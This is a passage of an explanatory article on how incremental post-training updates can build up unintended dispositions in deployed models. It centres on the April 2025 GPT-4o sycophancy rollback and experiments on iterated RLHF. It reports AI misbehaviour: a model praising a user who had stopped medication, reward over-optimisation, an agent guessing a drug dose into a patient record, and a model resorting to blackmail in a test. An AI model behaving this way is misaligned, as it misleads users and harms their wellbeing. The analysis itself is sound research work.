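# Incremental Post-Training Updates to Deployed AI Models and the Build-up of Unintended Dispositions

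## What an incremental update is and what can carry over from one model to the next

An incremental update is a retrained version of an AI model already in use, which the developer presents as an improvement to that model rather than as a new one. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that OpenAI shipped five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in just under a year after putting the model into ChatGPT. One update, in April 2025, made the model flatter and agree with users so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Such an episode could be a one-off accident or part of a slow change across a whole line of models. Telling these apart takes some vocabulary and a clear idea of what can pass from one version to the next.

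Developers train a language model in two stages. Pre-training runs the network over a large body of text and produces a base model, which can continue a piece of writing but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Incremental updates redo or extend the post-training because, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains, changes there are faster and cheaper. For example, the Allen Institute for AI raised the benchmark average of its small open model OLMoE from 35 to 48 while leaving most of the pre-training unchanged. Post-training can also use much less compute than pre-training. The Chinese developer DeepSeek spent about 147,000 GPU-hours on the reinforcement learning for its R1 model, compared with 2.8 million on pre-training its base model, though post-training's share of compute has grown since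 then.

### One name, several models

Kaplan (2026) writes in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that "[p]roviders update their models under unchanged names," so a model that passed its safety tests on release day may be a different model a month later. Whether that can happen depends on what the name refers to. Some names refer to a snapshot, which is one fixed set of weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. On its developer page *Chat Latest*, OpenAI recommends snapshots to anyone who needs consistent performance and behaviour. Other names are pointers, which the provider can move to new weights at any time. The name "chat-latest" refers to whatever model ChatGPT currently runs, and OpenAI moved it on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, according to its *Changelog*. GPT-4o had the same kind of pointer, "chatgpt-4o-latest".

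The format of a model's name does not show whether its weights can change. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5" points to the most recent dated snapshot, while "claude-sonnet-4-6", which has the same format, is a snapshot whose weights never change. Even a snapshot can behave slightly differently over time, because Anthropic sometimes changes the software around the model, such as safety classifiers and the logic that samples words. An outsider who notices a shift in behavior under a fixed name therefore cannot conclude from that alone that the model was retrained.

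An update is silent if users do not know about it, or know too little about it to expect changed behaviour. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is an example. OpenAI expected it to be subtle, did not announce it proactively, and later admitted that its release notes contained too little information.

### From base model to assistant

Suppose a parent mistakenly tells an assistant that the Great Wall of China is the only building visible from the Moon, and asks for a line about this for their daughter's school talk. Answer A is a charming sentence about astronauts spotting the wall from the Moon. Answer B explains that nobody can see the wall from that far away and offers a line about its length instead.

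A base model may produce neither, because it continues text and might follow the parent's message with another parent's message. Lambert gives the example of a base model that responds to a question about the capital of France with questions about Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning fixes this. Developers collect prompts with good answers, written by people or by existing models, and adjust the weights to make each next word of the good answer more probable. If the collection is full of answers like B, the model will tend to give similar answers.

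After that the developers need a way to say which of two passable answers is better. They show raters pairs such as A and B, ask which one they prefer, and train a second network, the reward model, to turn those choices into scores. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the difference between two scores to the chance that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

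Suppose 60 of 100 raters pick A because it does what the parent asked, it reads warmly, and some raters do not know the fact. A reward model that fits these votes scores A about 0.41 higher than B. In this example, that difference is the reward gap, which is the average reward for responses that show a behaviour minus the average for responses that do not.

Reinforcement learning then puts the scores to use. The assistant produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. (For mathematics and code, an automatic check such as a unit test can supply the score, and no rater's taste enters.) With nothing to hold it back, this process would turn a 60–40 split among raters into an assistant that gives answer A every time, because A always scores higher. So developers add a penalty for moving away from a reference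 model, usually the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. KL divergence measures the distance: it is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the new model favours answers that the reference model would rarely give. The quantity to maximise is

$$\text{average reward} - \frac{1}{k}\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{new model} \,\|\, \text{reference model})$$

where $k$ is the optimisation strength. (The literature is a trap here. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write β for this strength, while Lambert writes β for its reciprocal, so a large β means aggressive training in one text and cautious training in the other.)

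This objective has an exact solution, which real training only approximates. The odds of A against B in the new model equal the odds in the reference model multiplied by $e^{k(r_A - r_B)}$. Suppose A and B are the only possible answers and the reference model gives A 30% of the time. With the same raters' votes, $k=1$ raises A to 39%, $k=2$ to 49% and $k=10$ to 96%. Lambert notes that the reference model can also be a product of earlier reinforcement learning. In that case, 39% becomes the starting point and the same reward multiplies the odds again.

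Answer A is an example of sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating users when accuracy or their own interests call for something else. Shapira and colleagues measure a narrower form, counting how often a model endorses a false belief conveyed by the prompt. Their definition excludes mistakes that come only from ignorance, such as naming the Great Wall when someone neutrally asks what is visible from the Moon. Other researchers use the word more broadly, to cover behavior such as excessive praise, or comfort when the user needed an objection.

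The 60–40 vote is a made-up example, but in existing preference data, a response that matches the user's views is more likely to win the comparison. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises the analyses that found this, which are in the style of *Towards Understanding Sycophancy*.

 The reward model absorbs that preference along with everything else the raters liked.

### Disposition, drift and accumulation

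A disposition is a stable tendency across many prompts, so a single answer is little evidence of one. A model that accepts users' false premises in history, medicine and arithmetic alike has a disposition to do so. Kaplan uses the word for tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown, and calls any change in them drift. For judging updates, it is more useful to count only unintended changes between two versions as drift. If a developer sets out to make a model terser and succeeds, that change is not drift.

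Accumulation is drift in the same direction over several rounds, so that the total exceeds any single step. A round is one cycle of collecting feedback, training on it and producing a new version. Two other histories can leave a model in exactly the same state, as these invented rates of agreement with false premises show:

| History | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
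| Constant bias | 22% | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| One bad step | 10% | 10% | 22% | 22% |
| Accumulation | 10% | 14% | 18% | 22% |

Testing only version 4 gives 22% in every row. Comparing it with version 3 shows a four-point rise under accumulation, which a small test could easily miss, and no change in the other two cases. Comparing it with version 1 shows that the constant bias was there from the start, but telling one bad step from accumulation requires the whole series, since both have risen by 12 points. The difference matters for repair because going back to version 2 removes the whole rise from one bad step but only two-thirds of the rise from accumulation. Under a constant bias, there is no clean version to go back to.

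*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a real case that looks like accumulation. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and OpenAI saw a bigger jump with GPT-5.4 and another increase with GPT-5.5. These were separately named models and the habit was a harmless verbal tic, but it grew over several releases without anyone intending it. The rise alone does not show that each model took over the habit from the one before, because several unrelated causes pushing in the same direction would produce the same pattern.

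### Three routes of inheritance

A lineage is a sequence of models in which each inherits weights, training data or sources of reward from earlier ones.

The obvious way for tendencies to carry over is through the weights. Training continues from an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, so the new model starts with whatever tendencies that checkpoint had. Some chat models of 2023 refused to explain how to "kill" a computer process, as if the question were about violence. Lambert observes that such over-refusal can be much harder to remove from a model that has already gone through post-training than to avoid by starting from the base model. The KL penalty can add to the difficulty if the old assistant serves as the reference model, because it then discourages changes to bad habits as much as to good ones.

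People overlook that habits can carry over through training data. Developers have an existing model write answers, keep the best, and train the next model on them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) describes six rounds of this. For each prompt, the team typically drew between 10 and 30 answers from the latest chat model, usually the best checkpoint of the previous round, and used a reward model to pick the best one. Most of the resulting training data came from models, and in the early rounds it contained too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies. The team wrote rules to filter or rebalance these, which works for a habit that somebody has noticed and can describe as a pattern of words. It doesn't work for accepting a false premise, which has no characteristic wording. In the goblin case, OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality,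 and then found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, a model that never launched with that personality. OpenAI's explanation is that rewarded outputs became training examples in a loop. That fits the evidence, but the company's post does not report a comparison run without those examples, so we don't know how much the loop contributed.

The remaining route is through the people or models that judge the outputs. If the same raters, the same users' thumbs-up clicks or the same reward model score every round, the same preferences shape each new version. Old judgements can also be reused directly. In every round, the Llama Team trained its reward model on all the preference data gathered so far, after discarding near-ties, so votes from the first round still counted in the sixth. Earlier versions of Llama 3 also served as judges, grading code examples for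 the training set.

A lineage can therefore exist without any inherited assistant weights. According to Lambert, DeepSeek made R1 by taking more than 100,000 reasoning samples from an earlier model, R1-Zero, filtering them heavily, and using them to train the base model afresh, so R1 inherited R1-Zero's way of reasoning but not its weights. The Llama Team likewise describes its fine-tuning as starting from the pre-trained model, which implies, though not explicitly, that each round began again from there. A lineage can also pass between developers through data. The Allen Institute for AI built much of the instruction data for its Tülu 3 models from the outputs of other developers' models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1.

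"We retrained from the base model" is a weaker assurance than it sounds, and how much weaker depends on what else the developer reused. In the Great Wall example, suppose each round restarts from the same base model, with the same human-written examples, the same reward model and $k=1$. Answer A then goes from 30% to 39% every time. Reusing the judges produces only this constant bias, as long as their preferences don't change. But if a faithful sample of the previous assistant's answers replaces the human-written examples, fine-tuning brings the fresh base model to 39% before reinforcement learning begins, and reinforcement learning takes it to 49%, just as it would with inherited weights. Real pipelines mix in human-written answers and filter the rest, which can slow the climb, but a reward model that prefers A will also pick A more often when it selects which old answers to keep.

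## The April 2025 GPT-4o update and its rollback

OpenAI had already replaced the model behind the name GPT-4o several times before it released the version it had to withdraw. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* contain six dated entries for new versions in ChatGPT:

| Date | What OpenAI announced |
|---|---|
| 12 August 2024 | A version that users tend to prefer, without details of how its answers differ |
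| 3 September 2024 | Better use of uploaded files and of memory |
| 20 November 2024 | More natural writing, better suited to its audience; better work with files |
| 29 January 2025 | Training data up to June 2024 instead of November 2023; better science and mathematics; more emojis |
| 27 March 2025 | More intuitive and collaborative; better coding and instruction-following; fewer emojis |
| 25 April 2025 | Changes to when it saves memories; better problem-solving in science; more proactive in guiding conversations |

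OpenAI's count of five major updates to personality and helpfulness could match this list in two ways. It may leave out the September update, which mostly concerned files and memory, and include April's as the fifth, or it may cover only the five updates before April. None of the entries includes a measurement of sycophancy. In August 2024, OpenAI wrote that it would like to say exactly how the new answers differed, but that measuring and describing such changes was still a research problem. It had chosen the August version partly because users liked it in experiments, so user preference was influencing releases well before April 2025.

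### How OpenAI built and chose the April version

OpenAI explained on 2 May 2025 that its engineers often test many small training changes separately and then combine them into a single model. The April changes included new ways to use user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI initially thought that each may have helped make the combined model sycophantic.

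The change that drew the most attention was an additional reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes click thumbs-up because an answer agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each signal added to a weighted sum reduces the others' share of the total. OpenAI has not said what the primary signal consists of.

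This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI has not published the experiment that would test it, the same training run without the thumbs signal. For a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that teams examining the failed update concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. This agrees with the 2 May post, though both accounts probably come from the same internal review.

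Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as writing that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects on behaviour. A system message, or system prompt, is a set of standing instructions that the provider puts before every conversation. If that message contributed, some of the sycophancy came from text that OpenAI could edit in minutes rather than from the model's weights. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI has seen cases where stored facts about a user made sycophancy worse, but it has no evidence of a broad effect.

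According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI chose the April version from many candidates, which its engineers had made using slightly different recipes. The engineers kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, then gave these to some users in A/B tests, which compare how people respond to different versions of a product. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the responses of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure for the product team.

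Users' preferences may have influenced the model twice, first in training through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and again when OpenAI used A/B test results to choose which candidate to release. The second effect could occur without the first. Among many candidates, some will flatter more than others by chance, and if testers enjoy flattery, those candidates have an advantage.

### The warning before release

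Before a launch, OpenAI's experienced model designers talk with the candidate to see how it feels, which the company calls a "vibe check". OpenAI wrote that some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, that some were more concerned about tone and style, and that the hands-on testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy. In Hill and Valentino-DeVries's account, however, some staff had correctly identified the problem before the release. A member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them the team had found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

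OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a candidate model on fixed sets of prompts before any user sees it, generally looked good, including those for behaviour. But OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, although it had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while" and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, included a rule against sycophancy. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had trained and deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

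OpenAI decided to launch because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to let qualitative warnings block a release. The A/B result was also weaker evidence than it looked, because the test compared whole models. HH differed from the previous version in memory and scientific problem-solving as well as in manner, so users could have preferred it despite the flattery.

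### From launch to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished on 25 April. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Neowin (2025) reported that day that the new version was available in ChatGPT but not yet to developers through the API, the interface through which other software calls the model.

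Users complained over the weekend. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. In one of the more worrying exchanges, a user reported having stopped taking medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT praised the user for speaking the truth so clearly, according to Georgetown Law.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", in a post that BGR reproduced. He added that parts of it were very good and that some fixes would come the same day. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version for everyone, which took about 24 hours because it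 wanted to keep the service stable. The Decoder (2025) reported that paying users got the old version back last. According to Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive cited in the same article, sycophancy from fine-tuning is in the weights and OpenAI could not simply switch it off with a prompt. That would explain why the company also restored the previous version.

On 29 April, OpenAI recorded the reversal in its release notes and gave its first explanation in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI published its account of the reward signals and ignored testers on 2 May.

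### The version that came back

OpenAI's posts describe the restored model only as the previous version, with more balanced behaviour. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, the version from late March. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says it was the snapshot dated 20 November 2024. If that were right, the rollback would have undone the January and March updates as well.

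OpenAI more likely rolled back to the March version than to November's. The Times reporters had sources inside the company, and the release notes list March's version just before April's. The confusion may have come from the API, where OpenAI had put the March version under "chatgpt-4o-latest", a name that moves to newer versions, and planned to add a dated snapshot later. Anyone looking for the most recent dated snapshot could easily have ended up with November's.

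Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG, the March version, among the updates that Altman called sycophantic. They report that OpenAI restored it anyway because going back further would have lost its gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG may well have been more balanced than HH, the April update, and still too sycophantic. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, so users got back a version that had not been tested for it.

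GG then seems to have stayed in place for months. The release notes list only one later change to GPT-4o before GPT-5 replaced it as the default model in August 2025, an edit to GPT-4o's system instructions about generating images. The Times investigation found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The reporters do not sort these cases by model version, so it is not possible to tell from the total whether GG was more dangerous than the versions before it.

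### Did sycophancy rise from one version to the next?

To answer this, someone would have to give each version of GPT-4o the same prompts through the same interface and grade the answers the same way. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. The April version is the hardest to include because it was in use for only a few days and only in ChatGPT, so researchers could not run their usual automated tests on it through the API.

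After the rollback, researchers published a test of how models respond to requests for personal advice, including posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. VentureBeat reported that the researchers found sycophancy in all the models they tested, including GPT-4o. Myra Cheng, one of the researchers, said that they had used an API version of GPT-4o from late 2024. So GPT-4o was already sycophantic, at least in personal advice, before the January, March and April updates, but a test of that one version cannot show whether later versions were worse.

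Sam Paech designed Spiral-Bench to test whether models reinforce delusional thinking. The Decoder reported the results after GPT-5 came out. GPT-5 scored highest, with 87 points, and a DeepSeek model scored lowest, with 22.4. The Decoder called GPT-4o a "glazer", slang for a flatterer, and quoted it assuring a user that they were not paranoid but awake. If the release notes are complete, the GPT-4o version tested was probably GG or something close to it. GPT-4o still scored above Claude 4 Sonnet, which Anthropic marketed as safe, and this surprised even McLaughlin at OpenAI.

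These results do not form a trend, because they cover different situations and a model's score on one test of sycophancy does little to predict its score on another. *Syco-bench* contains four tests: whether a model sides with the user against a friend, whether it mirrors the user's position, whether it favours ideas attributed to the user, and whether it plays along with delusions. Across models, the four scores were only weakly related. A version of GPT-4o could therefore have become worse on one test and better on another, and a researcher who used a different test for each version might see a rise or fall in sycophancy caused only by the change of test.

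A larger comparison uses one method throughout but compares different models. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies, in addition to the GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 they had used in an experiment. Each message came from a person leaning one way on a decision, such as how much money to share with a stranger. Another model counted the considerations in each reply that supported that leaning and those that opposed it. Every model gave more support than opposition. There was only a small upward trend by release date since 2024, which could easily be chance (p = 0.136). The chart places GPT-4o at a single release date, so it would not show a rise between the model's November and April versions.

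*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who compared ChatGPT releases to spot changes in sycophancy. At least one account in the paper called the April release of GPT-4o objective and not sycophantic, the opposite of what OpenAI concluded.

### One bad update, slow growth or a constant bias

Without a series, the case rests on indirect evidence, and people can read it in three ways.

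The evidence only partly fits the first explanation, that the April problem came from a single mistake in weighting the reward signals. If it did, sycophancy should have stayed at about the same, tolerable level through March and jumped in April, and going back to the March version should have fixed it. There is good evidence for the jump. Users noticed within two days, testers had noticed earlier, and OpenAI found a cause specific to that update. But if Altman was right about the last couple of updates, the March version that OpenAI restored already had a milder form of the problem.

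Growth over several updates would explain that. If so, the March version, GG, should be worse than January's, and January's worse than November's, and the rollback should have removed only the last increment. Besides Altman's remark, the evidence includes a report in the Times investigation that a series of updates in early 2025 had made ChatGPT act more like a friend and confidant. In March, Altman and other leaders also received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. GG came out on 27 March, so unless the emails all arrived in the last days of the month, some concerned an earlier version, probably January's.

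This is testimony, however, and it covers three versions at most. Altman was writing casually during a public embarrassment, and Fortune's later description of "a series of updates" may echo his post. The March and April problems could also have been separate mistakes, with nothing carried over from one to the other. OpenAI also wanted some of the change. Its Model Behavior team had worked for years to make ChatGPT sound less like a prudent robot and more like a warm, empathetic friend. Intended warmth is not drift, even if it makes flattery more likely, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of the change between versions was deliberate.

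The remaining possibility is that users have always rewarded agreement a little too much. If so, every version that learned from their feedback should be somewhat sycophantic, and so should other companies' models. The test of the late-2024 version fits this, as does Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that all the models they compared leaned towards the user. Users also seem to have liked GPT-4o's manner. *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT* (Willison, 2025) notes that the March version went straight to second place on LM Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes between pairs of answers. Arena later found that the tone of an answer is related to how people vote, but cautioned that positive answers may also be better answers. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users missed the old personality that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for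 paying customers.

But users can find a chatbot too flattering. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, 1,500 people made decisions, some after talking to a standard chatbot and some after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the amount of validation people like best. The conversations were short and about set tasks, so the result may not apply to someone who talks to ChatGPT every evening. Still, it makes it less likely that HH won its A/B test by flattery alone.

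A constant bias also cannot produce a sudden jump unless something changes how much it affects the model, as the new weighting in April would. The first and third readings therefore fit together well: users' clicks favoured agreement all along, the primary reward signal limited the effect on the model, and in April OpenAI weakened that signal. This is the best-supported account of HH, but it leaves GG unexplained unless user feedback was already shaping the model in March.

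OpenAI's two posts do not quite match on whether the April update was the first to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in training. On 29 April, OpenAI wrote, as if describing normal practice, that it teaches its models using signals such as these clicks. On 2 May, it wrote that the April update had introduced a reward signal based on them. Willison, commenting on the second post, was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the clicks this way for the first time, after collecting them for a couple of years. Both of OpenAI's statements could be true if the clicks had earlier affected training by another route, such as helping to choose training examples. In that case, the same bias could have been present more weakly in March, and a gradual increase in its weight would look like growth to outside observers.

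### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI has not said how much weight the thumbs signal had, whether the March version used it, or how large HH's lead was in the A/B tests. Georgetown Law also asks how the April update compared with earlier models on OpenAI's benchmarks, and what tests OpenAI used to check its fixes. If OpenAI still has the weights of all six versions, it could run its current sycophancy tests on them and largely settle whether sycophancy grew across the versions.

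The scores would not show how a tendency passed from one version to the next. To trace that, outsiders would need to know what "combined" meant. OpenAI may have put all the separately tested changes into one recipe and trained a new model with it. Or it may have trained several branches and averaged their weights (model merging). The Times investigation describes candidates with different "recipes", but not how OpenAI assembled each one.

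OpenAI has also not said which checkpoint the April training started from, or whether it was the March model. It describes post-training in general as starting from a base model. The base model itself may have changed, since the January update added seven more months of training data, which developers usually do through further pre-training. If the April model started from the March model, it began with whatever sycophancy the March model had. If it started from a base model, the March model could have influenced it only through training examples or shared sources of reward. OpenAI fine-tunes partly on answers from existing models, but has not said which ones.

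## Choosing which checkpoint to train from

The starting checkpoint determines how much of the old assistant is in the new one before training begins. A developer can start from the base model, the supervised checkpoint (the base model after supervised fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning), the last release, or a blend of the last release's weights with those of an older checkpoint. OpenAI has not disclosed which checkpoint it started from for the April update.

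| Starting point | Work the developer keeps | Habits that come along |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Pre-training | Those from pre-training |
| Supervised checkpoint | Pre-training and fine-tuning | Also those in the fine-tuning answers |
| Last release | Everything | Also those that reinforcement learning added |
| Blend | Everything up to the older checkpoint, and part of what followed | Recent habits in a weaker form |

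Continuing from the latest checkpoint also keeps users' feedback relevant, because users rated the answers of the model they used, and a model restarted from an earlier checkpoint may rarely give those answers. But the KL penalty usually measures distance from the checkpoint where the round began, so over several rounds the model can move much further from the original than the penalty would allow in a single round.

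In the Great Wall example, one round raised the share of false answers from 30% to 39%. If the weights from before and after that round were averaged equally, the next round would start at about 34%. This assumes that averaging the weights also averages the log-odds, which is only roughly true in real networks.

### Four rounds with a flawless judge

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared starting points over several rounds of training to study over-optimisation, in which training keeps raising the reward model's score while the answers get worse. Human raters would have been too expensive for so many runs, so the study used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters and treated its judgements as the truth. The assistant had 410 million parameters, and the reward models trained to imitate the gold model had only 70 million or 160 million.

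Each round went as follows:

1. The latest assistant wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the judge picked the better one.
2. A new reward model learned from these comparisons. It could use the latest ones only, all comparisons so far, or a sample from every round that kept the total constant.
3. The researchers chose what to optimise: the newest reward model, a combination of the scores from all reward models so far, or a single model with their averaged weights.
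4. They chose the starting weights and ran 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The assistant started from the supervised checkpoint, from the previous round's result, or from a blend.

The blend followed the formula

$$\text{new start} = (1-\eta)\,(\text{previous start}) + \eta\,(\text{previous result})$$

where $\eta$ sets how much of the last round to keep. At $\eta=1$ this is the same as continuing. At any value above zero the starting point still moves every round, only more slowly.

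Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for every setting except one, which had four. They used a very light KL penalty, weighted at 0.0001 ($k=10{,}000$), so the assistant could move far from its starting point. It did so in the first round, and the judge's average score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. Later rounds avoided this collapse when the assistant restarted from the supervised checkpoint each time. The gap between the reward model's scores and the judge's narrowed from round to round, and it narrowed most when the reward model was trained on all comparisons so far. Gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

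Combining old reward models did not help much. With the small reward models, it was no better than using the newest one, but with the larger ones, combining their scores worked almost as well as pooling the data by the fourth round.

Restarting from the supervised checkpoint was the most robust choice. Assistants that continued from the previous result over-optimised again in round two and never recovered, with average judge scores at or below zero in rounds three and four. Wolf and colleagues argue that this happened because, after so much optimisation, the assistant's answers were too alike for reinforcement learning to find better ones. Blended starts improved steadily, but they did not fix the worst runs or quite match restarting.

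The comparison is not quite clean, because the assistants that continued had reward models trained on sampled comparisons, while the best restarting ones had the full pool. The fair match is with assistants that restarted using sampled comparisons, and these also improved every round, so the starting point does seem to be what mattered. But pooling might have helped the continuing assistants too. They also started from the result of a long first round in which over-optimisation was easy. Wolf and colleagues stress that stopping early is important for anyone who does not restart. A developer who continues from a good release is in a better position than these assistants were.

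### Whose errors a new round repairs

This experiment gives mixed evidence for the idea that unwanted tendencies accumulate. In support of the idea, damage stayed in the weights after its cause had weakened. The reward models got better at predicting the judge, but the continuing assistants still did not recover. A flaw from one bad round can therefore outlast the reward model that produced it.

However, repeated rounds of feedback improved the restarted assistants. Each round exposes the previous reward model's mistakes. For example, suppose the first reward model was trained on too few comparisons and learned to reward exclamation marks. The assistant then fills its answers with them, the judge marks those answers down, and the next reward model learns not to reward them.

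This works only because the judge is defined to be right. If the developer in the Great Wall example asks another thousand people with the same tastes, about 600 will again prefer the false answer, and the new reward model will estimate the same reward gap more precisely. New labels help the reward model predict what raters prefer, but they don't correct the raters' own factual mistakes. A team that measured success by the same people's votes, as OpenAI partly did with its A/B tests, would record the result as progress.

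Restarting protects well against a reward model's errors in predicting its judges' preferences. If the judges themselves tend to prefer flattering answers, restarting keeps the resulting bias constant without removing it.

### What developers have done

According to Wolf and colleagues, Anthropic was the first to use the iterated approach, and it restarted from the supervised checkpoint in every round of its 2022 training. It wanted to fix its reward models, which were unreliable among high-scoring answers because they had been trained on few of them. In its Llama 3 rounds, Meta averaged models and apparently also combined restarts with pooled preference data, the combination that later did best in Wolf and colleagues' simulation.

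Continuing makes more sense when updates are frequent. The software company Cursor trains its coding model Composer on users' reactions and can release a new checkpoint every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. They collect billions of tokens from use of the current checkpoint, turn users' reactions into rewards, adjust the weights, test for regressions and deploy the result. Because the cycle is fast, the feedback comes from almost exactly the model being trained. They write that using older feedback would raise the risk of over-optimisation. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the method increased the share of edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

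It also produced a drift that looks a lot like accumulation. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it was not penalised for code it did not write. The model began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward countered the shift away from editing, and the editing rate fell. The team noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised the rate.

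Composer's case shows that a developer can correct a continuing lineage without returning to an old checkpoint, at least if it catches the problem in time. But Composer's problem was easy to catch, because counting edits is simpler than spotting when a model agrees with a false premise.

Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open checkpoint from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and went back to that checkpoint to build Composer 2.5. A developer can combine the two approaches this way, making quick updates within a version and restarting from the original checkpoint for the next one.

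### How clean a restart is

Restarting from a checkpoint removes only the effects of training after it, and these can be small. In June 2026, Google DeepMind published a comparison of its production models Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had gone through pre-training and supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. The production models and these versions behaved much alike on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, a programming task on which they could cheat, and 50,000 prompts from real users. The researchers had not expected this and do not claim that it holds for other model families. For these Gemini models, going back to the supervised checkpoint would undo few of the traits the researchers measured.

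Sycophancy may follow the same pattern. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) applies three sycophancy tests to training checkpoints of three open models. Much of the sycophancy was already there by the end of supervised fine-tuning, and preference training often added little or nothing. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) traces some of it to the base model. On one measure of deference to the user's words, the base model of OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 0.42, and the two finished assistants made from it scored 0.43 and 0.46.

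These findings suggest that preference training contributes less to sycophancy than the GPT-4o episode implies, but they do not rule out the thumbs-up signal as a cause. Open training recipes generally have nothing like the thumbs-up data from ChatGPT's users, and a recipe that barely changes sycophancy is not evidence of what a stronger or more biased signal would do. Still, the findings mean that a developer who blames the last training round for a model's flattery should run the same test on the supervised checkpoint and the base model before restarting from either.

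Restarting from the base model can still bring back old traits if the new training answers come from an old model. When Google DeepMind trained the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the resulting model doubted that the year was 2026 and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. Neither trait persisted when the answers to the same prompts came from other developers' models. A trait passed on through training data weakens but can last. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) still finds one after ten generations of models.

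### Whether a trained trait survives the next round

A developer who continues from the last release inherits its tendencies, though new training may remove them. Evidence from open models suggests that much survives. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* compares checkpoints by which questions they give way on under pressure from the user. These patterns correlate at 0.65 to 0.99 between neighbouring post-training checkpoints of the OLMo and Tülu 3 models, compared with 0.01 to 0.13 for most neighbouring checkpoints during pre-training. A later checkpoint may give way less often overall but still be most likely to do so on the same questions.

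Experiments that install a trait on purpose and then train on something else give a more mixed picture. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, used tasks in which a model acts through simulated tools. In one, a user asks for a larger dose of a diabetes drug for a patient without saying how much. Before safety training, one model guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's record; afterwards it asked. Plaut trained four open models first for safety and then for helpfulness, and also in the reverse order. To measure survival, he compared models that had both stages with models that had only one:

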